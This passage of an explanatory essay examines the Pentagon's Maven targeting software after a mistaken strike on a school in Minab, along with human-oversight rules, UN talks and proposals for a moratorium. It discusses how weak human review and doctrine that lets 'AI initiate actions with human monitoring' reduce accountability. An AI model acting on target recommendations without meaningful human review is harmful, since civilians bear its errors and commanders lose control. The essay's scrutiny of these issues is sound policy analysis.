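After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong label can remain there and mislead someone else.

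The only public evidence that the new check works comes from one unnamed person, who told the Los Angeles Times that it had caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works without knowing how many errors it missed.

A machine check can examine every entry without getting tired, but it may also make people less careful. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data before it was built to do so, and they have more reason to relax now that it sometimes does. Suppose a list contains 100 wrong targets and reviewers working alone catch 70 per cent of them. The table shows what happens when a machine check comes first, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

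| Machine check catches | Reviewers then catch | Wrong targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine check | 70% | 30 |
| 80% | 70% | 6 |
| 80% | 10% | 18 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |

A good machine check reduces mistakes even if the human reviewers nearly stop looking, but a mediocre one can leave civilians worse off than they were without it. In the third row, there are fewer wrong strikes, but hardly anyone reviews the targets, and the approving commander still can't explain why a particular target was sound.

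War on the Rocks suggests a better use of the same technology, as a "live red team" that raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. If the software flagged that a building had three public entrances and a football pitch, the officer would have to answer that objection and could open the image to check it. This could support human review, as long as a lack of objections never counts as clearance to strike.

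### What national rules require

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs weapons, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator, so it can apply to software inside a weapon system. It may not cover a strike in which Maven recommends a building and an officer sends an ordinary missile to its coordinates, because the missile needs no autonomous functions and the software doesn't fire it.

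Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could bring list-making software under the department's autonomous weapons directive, but a separate rule on how officers review the software's output would be more direct.

The Cove sets the American wording beside that of Australia's other partners:

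| Rule | Subject | What it says about people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon systems | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | AI in defence | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | AI in defence | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australian policy (March 2026) | AI in defence | Lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls |

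The British and NATO rules are broad enough to cover target lists, but "appropriate" does not specify how long the officer on duty should look or what to open. War on the Rocks explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. A busy headquarters could easily merge these two questions.

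Australia's policy commits its forces to legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Cove recommends repeating reviews of decision-support software whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. This is sensible because an update can change the error rate without changing anything on the screen. The US government's break with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 showed that a military can lose a supplier suddenly. The Cove also finds that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation.

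US targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, and only the 2018 edition is public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the new text, which describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate them. The change matters for accountability because an action would go ahead unless the monitor stopped it, instead of waiting for an officer's approval.

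The new doctrine also includes more on reducing civilian harm and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, according to the Russian news portal Mail.ru. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

President Trump issued a memorandum in June 2026 telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists accountability among the memorandum's four pillars and summarises that pillar as protecting privacy and banning the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Those limits are worthwhile, but they do not address who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

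### Talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, the United Nations held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on military AI, a subject broad enough to include target recommendations. Human Rights Watch urged states to use the meeting to discuss red lines and how the duty of precaution applies to AI. It complained that earlier declarations and summits had produced mostly abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties.

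The more formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, do not cover lists that a commander must sign. Before the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

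Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

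Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a less specific account from China's state news agency, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

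TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, and that they haven't decided what counts as a major action. Under Bessent's wording, a president's order to start a campaign would already count as human involvement. The strike on the Minab school and 20-second approvals in Gaza would both have complied. The understanding may be worth having as a barrier to fully automatic warfare, but it doesn't require the person involved to review the decision.

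### The military case for speed

Armed forces have serious reasons to want this software. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Bloomberg that AI does the first screening of incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on verification. If a commander finds a missile launcher ten minutes sooner, the missile may never reach the soldiers or town its crew was targeting. Better information can also spare civilians, for example by showing that a clinic has opened next to a target.

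Connecting data systems also has advantages. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Staff could miscopy or omit something in each transfer. The people choosing targets never saw the 2019 note about the Minab school because it was in an unconnected system, so part of that failure supports more integration.

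There is only weak evidence so far that the software has protected civilians. *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, in The New Republic, quotes a defence official calling Maven a "better layer of protection" and reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 staff to nine. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are too old to describe the 2026 version, but they show why an army should publish new ones before it asks for trust in the software.

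Somalia offers a rough comparison. In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the next two years it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase came from more strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike. Trump had also declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, so the figures can't isolate Maven's effect. They do show that an increase in strikes could easily cancel out an improvement in each one.

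Faster strikes also don't guarantee military success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who says that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By late November 2026, nearly nine months after the opening attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region. If faster strikes don't shorten a war, the claim that they save lives overall is much weaker.

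### Moratorium, redesign or existing law

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have new rules, partly because commanders may be unable to question the lists. Under Human Rights Watch's conditions for lifting the moratorium, systems must not use unreliable data or data that armies gathered in violation of people's rights, humans must make informed decisions, and every system must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The group argues that armies are fielding these systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

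The best reason for a moratorium is that it puts the burden of proof on the army. At present, civilians are harmed while officers find out whether the software works. Armies that claim their reviews are sound could run planted-target exercises, which harm nobody, and show the results before using a list in war.

The main difficulty with a full moratorium is enforcement. An outsider can't tell from a crater whether software proposed the target, and the United States still classifies which of its strikes Maven aided. A full moratorium would also stop uses that are fairly easy to check, such as finding rocket launchers in photographs. States could start with a moratorium on software that scores people, where a wrong entry is hardest for a reviewer to notice. That wouldn't address the kind of error that destroyed the Minab school, which requires checks on dates and sources.

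War on the Rocks takes the opposite view of speed. It argues that Western armies cannot gain the full advantage of AI under their present form of oversight, so they should redesign it and agree now on which judgements stay human. Its example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, since no algorithm can settle whether killing him is worth the collapse of the talks.

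The proposal is realistic about what armies want, and the article acknowledges that questioning a machine can use up the time the machine saved. The proposal's weakness is that it treats the pace of strikes as fixed. The figure of about 86 seconds per decision assumes that one person decides on all 1,000 strikes in a day, but an army can add reviewers or, for planned targets, strike fewer places. Redesigning oversight to fit 86 seconds makes sense when the target is an incoming missile, but much less when it is a building that has been on file for ten years.

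The Pentagon says that its use of AI follows existing law and that humans make the decisions. That law requires commanders to verify targets, and it binds the United States and Israel without a new treaty. But Lyngaas reports that, apart from making commanders responsible, the law places no explicit limits on where in the process an army may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors.

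A defence ministry could order every measure in this section under existing law, without waiting for the international talks in Geneva to produce an agreement. An officer who then approved a listed target without opening the evidence could face military discipline.
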